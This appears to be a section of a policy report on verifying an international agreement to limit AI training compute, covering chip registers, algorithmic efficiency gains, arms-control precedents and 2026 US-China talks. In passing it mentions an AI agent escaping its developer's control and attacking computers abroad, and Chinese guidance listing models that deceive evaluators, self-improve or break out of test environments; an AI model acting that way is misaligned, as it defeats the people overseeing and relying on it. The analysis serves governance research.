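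Rahman prefers a chip register with location checks, rated highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states. Whistleblower programmes are also rated highly effective against private groups, but their rating against states is low. The cut-off for registration should consider a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Counting memory would force a developer to run about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run by roughly half.

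### The same capability on fewer chips

Hardware rules can become less effective without anyone breaking them, because better algorithms need less computing. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, compared more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computing needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year, though the halving time could plausibly be from two to 22 months. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* also puts the yearly gain at about threefold.

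In the earlier example, a run of 10^26 operations took 32,000 H100s 90 days. At a threefold yearly gain, the number needed for the same capability after two years is

32,000 ÷ 3² ≈ 3,600.

Algorithmic progress may now be much faster. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured how much less computing later models needed to match the scores of earlier ones, using models from 2023 to 2025. One way of averaging the results gave a 16-fold yearly reduction, and another gave 60-fold. The post estimates about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 200-fold.

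One reader of the version on the forum LessWrong objected that a few models produced most of this result. Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, for example, used an unusual amount of computing for what they could do, so later models easily improved on their efficiency. The reader expected that excluding such models would give a result close to earlier estimates. This objection is a good reason to doubt that the best methods improve 60-fold a year. It is less reassuring for a treaty, because even if the first developer to reach a capability did so inefficiently, later developers can still reach it with much less computing.

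A public contest gives a cleaner measurement, though on a very small scale. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold gain. If that took two years, training speed rose nearly sixfold a year.

The table applies several rates to the 32,000-chip run. The slowest, 1.5-fold, is the rate Rahman assumes if a treaty also restricts AI research. The last column shows when the run would fit on 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty would let anyone own without registering.

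| Yearly gain | H100s needed after one year | After two years | Years until 16 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 21,000 | 14,000 | 19 |
| 3-fold | 11,000 | 3,600 | 7 |
| 16-fold | 2,000 | 125 | 2.7 |
| 20-fold | 1,600 | 80 | 2.5 |
| 60-fold | 530 | 9 | 1.9 |

The fastest rates probably could not continue for long, since they reflect how quickly developers caught up with particular models during a period of very heavy investment. But even the threefold rate makes the other gaps much wider. A cluster of 3,600 H100s draws about 3.6 megawatts, well below the level at which outsiders could expect to notice it. With Rubin chips, the same job would take about 900 accelerators, or 13 racks. A scattered run for the same capability would need only slightly more than 10^25 operations, so the cost in Rahman's simulation would fall from $3.8 billion to not much more than $31 million.

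### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026 OpenAI released data that suggest pretraining is improving faster than before. Its paper *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to solve important open problems in mathematics.

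In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures and found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate and takes about one year at the new rate.

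A developer can lower the loss with better methods or with more computing, and the published figures do not separate the two, so they do not show that the computing needed for a given capability is falling seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI doing the research. The forum post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that two years of delayed research produced results just as OpenAI began using computing power it had not previously put into pretraining, which would make part of the drop a one-off.

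According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader indexes of AI capability show no matching break in the trend. METR tentatively attributes the discrepancy to differences in how well models use long outputs.

METR found separate evidence of faster progress at Anthropic. The company's benchmark scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to METR's finding quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the assessment is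 right, a treaty that assumes threefold gains could be out of date sooner than its drafters expect.

OpenAI proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on loss and not only on the amount of computing. Such a limit would not become obsolete when training became more efficient. However, loss scores are comparable only if companies use the same test and divide text into tokens in the same way. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft has published a comparable score, 0.819, for one of its models, but needed OpenAI's permission to use the test. A verifier would also have to run the model to check its score, which is impossible if the model is hidden.

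### What a limit on training operations leaves out

A model's capability also depends on what its developer does after pretraining. OpenAI's loss figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years later, although the models improved greatly. As thezvi points out, almost all of that progress came from post-training and from the move to models that reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up around the time developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing for each answer.

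The wording of a threshold can therefore determine whether it covers a training run. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and the same amount on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.8 × 10^26, but a limit of 10^26 that counts only pretraining would allow the run. An even split is realistic. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a 2025 forum discussion, estimated that Grok 4 used almost as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

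Counting every operation that contributes to the final weights, including those used to generate the attempts from which the model learns, would close this loophole. The verifier would then need to distinguish these attempts from answers generated for users, even though the chips do nearly the same work for both. Reinforcement learning is also easier than pretraining to spread over many sites, which is why Rahman simulated only pretraining.

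A rule that counts all training would still miss inference, the computing done when a model is used. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* compares extra training to better intuition, and extra inference to slower, more methodical thinking. A developer can make up for some missing training by letting a model think for longer or try a problem many times. Neither changes the model's weights, so a limit on training wouldn't apply. An agreement could instead limit the total number of accelerators, which inference also needs, but that would restrict all ordinary AI services too.

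### Has AI outgrown hardware policy?

The most direct challenge to hardware-based policies is *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026), from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House. It argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint. Chips get past export controls because smuggling is so profitable. Developers can increasingly improve models through better algorithms and designs instead of more computing, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. And the countries that benefit most from AI may be those that adopt it quickly, often with small models that do not need the best chips.

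The comment is about denying chips to China, so its point about smuggling applies less to an agreement that lets both sides keep their chips, but its point about efficiency applies fully. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which about 1,100 H100s could perform in 90 days under the earlier example's assumptions. A threshold of 10^26 operations would not have affected it, and satellites would have had little chance of finding a cluster that small.

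Chatham House still supports hardware controls but argues against relying on them alone. It recommends combining export controls with computing thresholds, limits on what users can ask of advanced models, and checks on who rents computing through the cloud. It also accepts that export controls have restricted the computing available to Chinese companies.

Frontier developers still build the largest clusters they can. OpenAI's account of how it makes a model starts with building "a large computer", and the company credits investment in computing for part of its progress in 2026. According to the 2025 forum discussion, single companies would have one-gigawatt campuses by 2026, such as OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. A gigawatt could power about a million H100s, which would complete a run of 10^26 operations in three days. Better algorithms do not remove the reason to build such sites, because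 a developer with a hundred times more chips can use the same algorithms.

An agreement that halted frontier training would therefore apply mainly to machines that are hard to hide. Keeping an existing capability from spreading is much harder, because the threshold would have to fall as training became more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to drop to about 10^24 within about four years. About 400 H100s can perform that many operations in 90 days, so inspectors would then have to monitor many universities and ordinary companies as well as the few firms at the frontier.

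## What inspections reveal, and what states have accepted before

Most of the checks described so far, apart from remote searches, require a government to let a rival learn something about its data centres. Inspectors who count accelerators in a building also learn how well the operator guards it, and perhaps who else uses it. The same problem has prevented many agreements on other weapons.

### Why arms control is rare

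Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states keep building weapons when both sides would save money by agreeing not to. Fear of cheating is only part of the explanation, because a state can prove that it is complying by allowing inspections. The other part is that inspectors who confirm that a base has no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

In this model, one state might arm and another watches it. A deal needs enough openness for the watching state to detect cheating, but not so much that the watching state would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned. If detecting cheating requires more openness than that, no deal is possible, even though both states would gain from one. The result also holds when both sides can arm.

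States can avoid revealing secrets to inspectors when compliance can be checked from outside. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could watch the dockyards. The same governments failed to limit air and land forces, which would have needed inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because its military stocks were so low that it didn't want anyone to find out, even France, which relied on it for protection.

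Iraq, a more recent example, had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 (though it hoped to restart them), but it kept obstructing inspectors, and American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons. The disputed sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office in charge of his personal security. At the time, the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman believe that without this threat Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. Nobody can test that, but captured recordings show Saddam's officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

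### How likely detection has to be

The openness that a deal needs depends on how tempting it is to cheat. As a rule of thumb, cheating is unattractive when

chance of being caught × cost of being caught > expected gain.

Suppose a government would lose 100 units of whatever it values if it were caught carrying out a secret training run. If it expects to gain 20 from the run, a detection chance just above 20% is enough to deter it. The chance has to exceed 95% if the expected gain is 95, and even certain detection would not deter it if the expected gain is above 100.

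The prospect of a decisive lead in AI would make cheating harder to deter. A government that expected a lasting military advantage would see a very large gain from cheating. It might also expect little punishment if caught, because a rival that had fallen far behind might be unable to retaliate. Detection therefore helps only if it comes in time for a response. Daley (2026) makes the same point in *Proving the Negative* about a training run discovered only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

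In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would be possible however great the temptation to cheat, if monitoring detected cheating immediately and revealed nothing else. A cheater would gain no head start and would return to the open arms race it would have faced without a deal. In practice, the monitoring that detects cheating fastest is also likely to reveal the most other information.

For chips on a register, near-certain detection does not take very many checks. Raising the chance of noticing 32,000 missing chips from 95% to 99.9% would take about 4,400 random checks instead of 1,900, though more checks mean more visits.

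### When permitted and forbidden uses look alike

Some technologies make the trade-off much worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute this to two properties. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology is likely to expose secrets unrelated to the agreement.

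They applied these tests to 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft, artillery: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material: intrusive inspections, but ones that states could accept | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

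Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there is the ban on biological weapons, which has serious verification problems.

A technology can also leave the dead zone or avoid it. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for spacecraft and nuclear missiles, so the United States wanted inspections to verify a proposed freeze on missiles, and the Soviet Union refused. By the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and looked quite different from space rockets, and the two countries agreed limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites more than the change in the missiles' appearance. Either explanation would be useful for AI, since governments can improve their sensors and make permitted equipment look different. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons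 for AI Treaties* that the START I treaty required different types of missile to have distinguishing features. A pod with an interconnect limit would serve a similar purpose, because its wiring would show that it was for inference.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI itself in the dead zone. Their reasoning is mainly about software, where signs of military use would be deep in code that states would not want to show. They suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what they possess, though other states could then respond only after the damage was done. They did not classify accelerators or network equipment. Their study excluded microprocessors as components and communications technology as a supporting technology. However, they expected most excluded items to be widely used and hard to identify as military or civilian.

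Daley places large AI clusters between missile silos, which satellites can see, and biotechnology, where the same tank can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A cluster is a conspicuous industrial site, but it may serve ordinary customers, researchers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces at the same time. Network equipment is closer to the dead zone because ordinary data centres use much of it too. The "dead zone" label therefore seems about right for ordinary switches but too pessimistic for the biggest clusters.

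The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, rejects the whole approach. It considers AI a general-purpose capability, not a class of weapons to count and cap, and argues that states are really competing over inputs such as computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a good objection to a treaty that counts AI systems, but a weaker one to a hardware agreement, which would count one of those inputs.

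### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect explosions in the air or the ocean, but seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors.

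The two sides argued for years over how many inspections to allow. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted 20, according to a chronology in TIME. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven, and the Soviet Union said it might agree to two or three.

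The United States and the Soviet Union were now only about four on-site inspections a year apart, though they also disagreed about procedures. The American government thought it needed seven a year because the Soviet Union could hide underground tests of less than five kilotons. But The Harvard Crimson argued in March 1963 that advances in seismology had made the demand for inspections look unwarranted. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Kennedy administration officials disagreed among themselves about the number. Daley sees both countries' figures as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

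Replacing inspectors with automatic instruments did not remove the suspicion. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union proposed three American locations for its sealed "black boxes", near Los Alamos, Hanford and Savannah River, all centres of nuclear weapons work.

On 15 July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the offer of inspections. The American and British negotiators replied that they would accept a test ban in three environments without inspections, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

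A limit on training runs would raise similar questions. Governments would have to decide the smallest hidden run that inspectors must be able to find, how quickly they must find it, and with what probability. Engineers can estimate what each choice would cost.

### Monitors at the factory gate

In 1987 the superpowers accepted inspections much more intrusive than those they had argued over in 1963. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not track them reliably.

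The United States first proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in American factories on those terms. Under the final plan, each side could station 30 people outside a missile plant in the other's country to check only whether banned missiles were leaving. They never went inside, but they watched the fence and measured anything leaving that was large enough to contain a banned missile, using an X-ray scanner when necessary. The United States also devised a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

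American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations and judged the remaining risk acceptable. The two countries destroyed more than 2,600 missiles. Twenty-six years after the treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing a banned missile, and it later withdrew. Baker tentatively considers American monitoring adequate even in this case, because the United States probably discovered the missile before Russia gained much from it.

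Baker suggests similar monitoring at the gates of chip factories. At a packaging plant, inspectors could count the finished accelerators without seeing how the plant makes them. But a missile of the wrong type was a violation as soon as it left the gate, while an accelerator is usually legal until somebody uses it for a forbidden run. Inspectors could therefore get a reliable count at the gate, but they would still need access to data centres.

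### The nuclear record

Baker examined three groups of nuclear agreements: those meant to stop more countries from acquiring weapons, those in which Washington and Moscow limited their own, and bans on testing. In each group, the strongest verification system has had no known major failure. Weaker early systems did worse. For example, until the 1990s the IAEA concentrated on declared facilities, and Iraq came close to building a bomb using secret ones, some next door to those inspectors visited.

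Few attempts to cheat have tested the strongest systems, so their good record is weak evidence of how they would cope with a determined government. In its report for 2021, the IAEA was still assessing whether 60 of the 132 countries under its strongest system had undeclared nuclear material or activities. The agency also relies on help from spies. It has investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear facilities in four countries, and in three of them it began mainly because intelligence agencies had tipped it off.

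For the most sensitive material at declared sites, the IAEA aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detecting a diversion. By the rule of thumb above, a 90% chance would deter a government whose expected gain was less than nine tenths of what it would lose if caught, but it might not deter one that expected a decisive lead in AI.

Baker is nevertheless fairly optimistic about AI chips, concluding that with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have already managed. Nearly all countries tell the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. States have also let inspectors work close to secret equipment. Under the later New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that hid their design. Baker roughly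 estimates that inspecting AI data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less. The IAEA spent about $150 million on nuclear inspections in 2022.

The first preparation is to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owner's secrets or creating security weaknesses. The second is to start with a limited system that has the legal authority to expand. The IAEA's inspectors began with research reactors, then covered all of a country's declared facilities, and gained wider powers to look for secret ones only after the failure in Iraq. Those powers required a new agreement with each country, and many countries still have not signed one.

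The first preparation is far from complete. Baker's argument assumes chips with built-in verification features, and two years later Baker and colleagues doubted that existing chips were secure enough. A limited first system looks more achievable, since governments could start by counting chips at packaging plants.

### Plutonium and chips

| | Fissile material | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| **Counting** | Inspectors weigh and sample a bulk material | Separate items with serial numbers |
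| **Amount that matters** | 8 kg of plutonium, by the IAEA's estimate for one bomb | 32,000 H100s for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations |
| **Civilian demand** | Mainly nuclear power | AI services and research in much of the economy |
| **Useful life** | Thousands of years or more | Probably several years |
| **Improvement** | The amount needed for a bomb changes little | NVIDIA's rated speed per chip rose fourfold from the H100 to Rubin |
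| **Concealment** | Easy to carry, but processing leaves traces | Bulky and power-hungry in use, but hard to detect when switched off |

Chips are easier to count than uranium, and their manufacture is more concentrated than uranium supply. A government would also have to hide 4,000 servers for that run, but only a few kilograms of metal for a bomb. However, enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can collect by wiping a surface, and Baker knows of no equivalent for AI. Civilian demand for chips is also wider, so inspectors would have to visit many more businesses that have their own secrets.

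Because chips go out of date, a hidden stock should become less of a threat than hidden plutonium. Baker suggests storing retired chips until they are obsolete instead of sending inspectors to watch their destruction. But better algorithms let the same hidden chips train more capable models. Inspectors could therefore stop worrying about old chips only if hardware became obsolete faster than algorithms made it more useful.

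### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, argues in an essay that solving one problem in verifying AI can make another worse. Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China must each declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it.

To check such a run, a monitor might want records of the chips, their connections, how busy they were and the network traffic. The same records could reveal how quickly the country can bring computing power into use, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites support military work. AI makes these conclusions easier to draw. A rival might combine simple totals with satellite images, job advertisements and published research to work out when a company plans to finish its next model. The monitored country also has to worry about what future AI systems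 could learn from the stored records.

A country that fears inspections will be used for spying hands over less information. The monitor then becomes less certain about compliance and asks for more, or uses better AI to analyse what it already has, which makes the other country more cautious. Meanwhile, domestic opponents of the agreement present every remaining doubt as proof that nobody can verify it. In the test-ban debates, opponents pointed out that an explosion in a large underground cavity produces a weaker seismic signal. This was true, but nobody was sure how practical it would be to hide a test this way. Satisfying such critics requires more intrusive monitoring, which renews the fear of spying.

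This argument can't be tested against an AI agreement because none exists, and the history supports its separate steps better than the whole cycle. Better monitoring has also sometimes made agreement easier. Satellites reduced the need for inspections in the 1970s, and the INF sensor made inspections less revealing. Better monitoring seems to help when it works from outside or checks something narrower. Daley's warning applies more to tools that extract extra information from the same access.

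Daley also limits the argument to rivals that both want early warning. A country that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to join. For rivals that do want early warning, Daley recommends "filterability", which means separating the evidence of compliance from everything else and letting the monitored country check what the other side collected, kept and passed on. Daley admits that nobody knows whether this would work for large AI clusters against a hostile state.

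### Answers of yes or no

The narrowest check would give the verifier only a yes or no. The INF sensor came close to this, and a trusted cluster that re-runs part of a computation could report only a pass or a fail. Cryptographers have a mathematical version, the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An operator might use one to prove that a model had passed a required test while keeping its weights secret.

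Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, built a framework for auditing AI systems with zero-knowledge proofs. They recommend the full method for occasional audits on demand because of the trade-off between cost and assurance. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) presents a way to prove that a system meets its specification without disclosing the design, and describes such uses of zero-knowledge proofs as still rare. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines whether a check on an AI's output can be both fast and private. It cites earlier work showing that fast checking has limits for some computations even when privacy isn't required. All three papers concern dealings with regulators, customers or business partners, who are much less dangerous opponents than a rival state.

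Zero-knowledge proofs would weaken the first step in Daley's cycle by giving the monitor less to analyse. But even yes-or-no answers reveal something when the verifier asks repeatedly. If a site had to prove every day that it had done no large-scale training, the first day without a proof would show when a run began. A quarterly proof would reveal much less, but a very large cluster could finish a forbidden run long before the next proof was due.

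A proof also covers only the computation it describes, so the verifier would still need to count chips, account for how their time is used and search for secret sites. These checks would reveal the locations and capacity that a government may most want to protect. Daley points out that a proof can't settle how much risk is acceptable or who should judge ambiguous evidence.

Daley therefore wants experts to test the methods together before governments commit to negotiating positions. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing ways to verify a ban on all nuclear tests. The resulting network of about 300 sensor stations detected all six of North Korea's known tests, although the treaty it was built for has never taken effect. Work on AI would have to move much faster. Daley suggests short rounds of tests, perhaps beginning with separate national exercises,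 to measure what each method detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

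## Which states and firms would have to take part

Two governments could start an agreement on AI hardware, but they would need others before long. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, roughly estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, it estimates that the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

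### The smallest useful membership

The United States and China also hold most of the chips. Epoch AI surveyed publicly known AI clusters in 2025 and found about three quarters of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China. The survey covered only a small part of the world's 20.2 million accelerators. If the same proportions hold for all of them, other countries would have about 2 million chips. That would be enough for about 60 simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^26 operations each, if the chips performed like H100s.

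Many of those chips belong to American cloud companies, which the US government could order to accept monitoring. Inspectors would still need the host country's permission to enter. Daley notes that a real agreement would depend on the other states that host relevant chips, cloud services or distributed training.

Counting accelerators at the factory would require Taiwan's participation, because TSMC does so much of the packaging there. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would not sign a treaty with it as an equal party. The IAEA has dealt with the same problem since the 1970s. Taiwan is not a member, but the agency inspects its nuclear facilities under an arrangement that includes the United States. Inspectors for an AI hardware treaty seem more likely to come from neutral countries than from China, because Taiwan's government would not want Chinese officials in its most valuable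 factories.

| Participant | What the agreement would need from it | Main loss | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NVIDIA's sales records, access to data centres | Secrecy, and possibly its lead | Evidence that China has no secret project |
| China | Access to data centres and to the plants that package Huawei's chips | Secrecy about its chip output | Evidence about American projects, and perhaps legal access to foreign chips |
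| Taiwan | A count on TSMC's packaging lines | Some trade secrets | Secure sales to both sides |
| South Korea | Records of memory sales | Customers' confidentiality | Legal sales of fast memory to China |
| Netherlands and Japan | Records of where lithography machines go | Sales to countries that refuse to join | Agreed rules in place of American pressure |
| Countries with large data centres, such as Malaysia | Inspections | Freedom to rent chips to anyone | A reliable supply of chips |

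The first three are probably indispensable. South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan would make cheating harder, mainly by helping inspectors notice a secret factory or a false count. Most of the gains for countries other than the United States depend on Washington relaxing its export controls for members.

Companies would carry out much of the work that verification requires. NVIDIA and Huawei would hand over serial numbers, and cloud companies would install taps and meters. Developers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would have to make code, data and weights available for re-running. The leading developer stands to lose the most, though it would lose less under a rule that also binds its rivals than by slowing down alone.

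The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that over 1,300 people working at leading AI developers signed an appeal in July 2026. They asked Washington to coordinate with other countries on ways to control the speed of automated AI research. Opening up to a competitor is harder than calling for coordination. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier that year to stress-test each other's public models.

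A foreign inspector would need access that neither Chinese nor US law yet gives to independent evaluators at home. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese regulators can examine the training data and algorithms behind a public AI service, but the rules do not let an outside evaluator stay inside a laboratory during training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed such evaluators for American companies, but US regulations do not require them.

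The US and Chinese governments are gaining power over their AI developers. The United States has used export controls to decide who may use certain models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes China as moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users. Beijing has also sent officials to AI laboratories to discuss holding back the most advanced models, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. A government that can stop a company from releasing a model can probably also make it admit inspectors.

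### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, set up the dialogue in September during trade talks. They held a first session on the risks and benefits of AI, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

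Xi visited Washington days later. Afterwards both governments announced the dialogue, which is due to meet again by the end of November, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's account, which uses the term "super intelligence" because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes AI sound fake. Xinhua, China's state news agency, confirmed the same points in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) but kept the usual name.

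Like a Cold War hotline, the channel could let one government warn the other, for example, that an AI agent had escaped its developer's control and was attacking computers abroad. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. According to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, Bessent has suggested that later talks could cover responses to uncontrollable AI agents, and to terrorists or other private groups gaining the ability to make cyber or biological weapons.

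On 10 November Bessent added that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

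Bessent later told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to the US government broadcaster VOA. Such a commitment would also be very hard to verify through hardware, because an accelerator does the same arithmetic whether or not an officer approves the result.

None of these announcements limits training runs or chips, and none mentions inspections. The governments have agreed to warn each other, but each will decide for itself what to report.

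### Would either side slow down?

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has supported a slowdown. Trump asked American companies not to slow AI development, and wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that he said China's position was the same. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected any "globalist regulation" of AI, though he also said that AI had some bad elements and needed watching.

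Vice President JD Vance has been less definite. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* recounts that when an interviewer asked whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, Vance said he did not know, because China might keep going. Good verification could resolve his doubt about China, but it would not change Trump's mind, because Trump objects to the limits themselves.

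Xi has repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control, and China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing it. A Chinese standards committee has published guidance that lists risks including models deceiving evaluators, improving themselves and breaking out of test environments. It recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is not binding.

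However, Beijing objects to measures that could stop it from catching up with the United States. An immediate halt would keep China slightly behind for as long as the agreement lasted. A higher limit, one that American developers had reached and Chinese developers had not, would let China close the gap while American companies waited. The two governments could therefore agree on how to verify a limit but not on where to set it.

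### Why Beijing distrusts American chips

Export controls keep advanced chips in fewer countries but push China to develop its own supply. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators generally think further American restrictions will only make Chinese firms more self-sufficient. The controls have also made China suspicious of monitoring features in American chips.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over possible "back doors" in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to report their location, and cited American experts who believed NVIDIA already had the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely. It told NVIDIA to explain the risks and provide documents. The company denied that its chips had back doors, and a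 few days later its chief security officer wrote that they had no kill switches and should never have them.

The concern about tracking was reasonable, since NVIDIA announced its location-checking software, Fleet Intelligence, that December, and the Chip Security Act would require some form of location check. Nobody has published evidence of a remote off switch. Chinese officials have similar worries about American software. MacCarthy reports that in 2026 they told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that would let the US government monitor how people used the models.

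If Washington uses location checks to stop China from getting chips, Beijing will be less willing to accept those checks as neutral monitoring. Inspectors could avoid much of this problem by counting chips at packaging plants and using external taps that both sides have examined.

The dispute over chips also affects the talks. The American rule on remote access to chips came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China has its own export restrictions to use. It had banned shipments to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics, and then suspended the ban until late November.

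Export controls give the United States something to offer China, which might accept monitoring in exchange for being able to buy advanced chips legally. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Trump suggested in a Fox News interview that NVIDIA might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. If the United States allowed those sales without asking for monitoring in return, it would lose one of its best inducements.

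### Four designs

| Design | Reason to join | Who inspects | Penalty for cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the United States and China | Evidence about the main rival | Each side's own staff | The other side resumes development |
| Club of supplier states | Access to chips | Suppliers or auditors they approve | No new chips |
| International agency | Equal treatment, technical help | The agency's staff | Referral to governments |
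| MIRI's draft treaty | Security, access to AI infrastructure | A joint technical body, alongside American and Chinese monitoring | Sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of the project |

A bilateral agreement would be the simplest to negotiate and change. Each side could use inspectors it trusted and would know that its own data centres faced the same treatment. But the agreement would not cover chips in other countries, so the two governments would eventually have to persuade or pressure those countries to take part.

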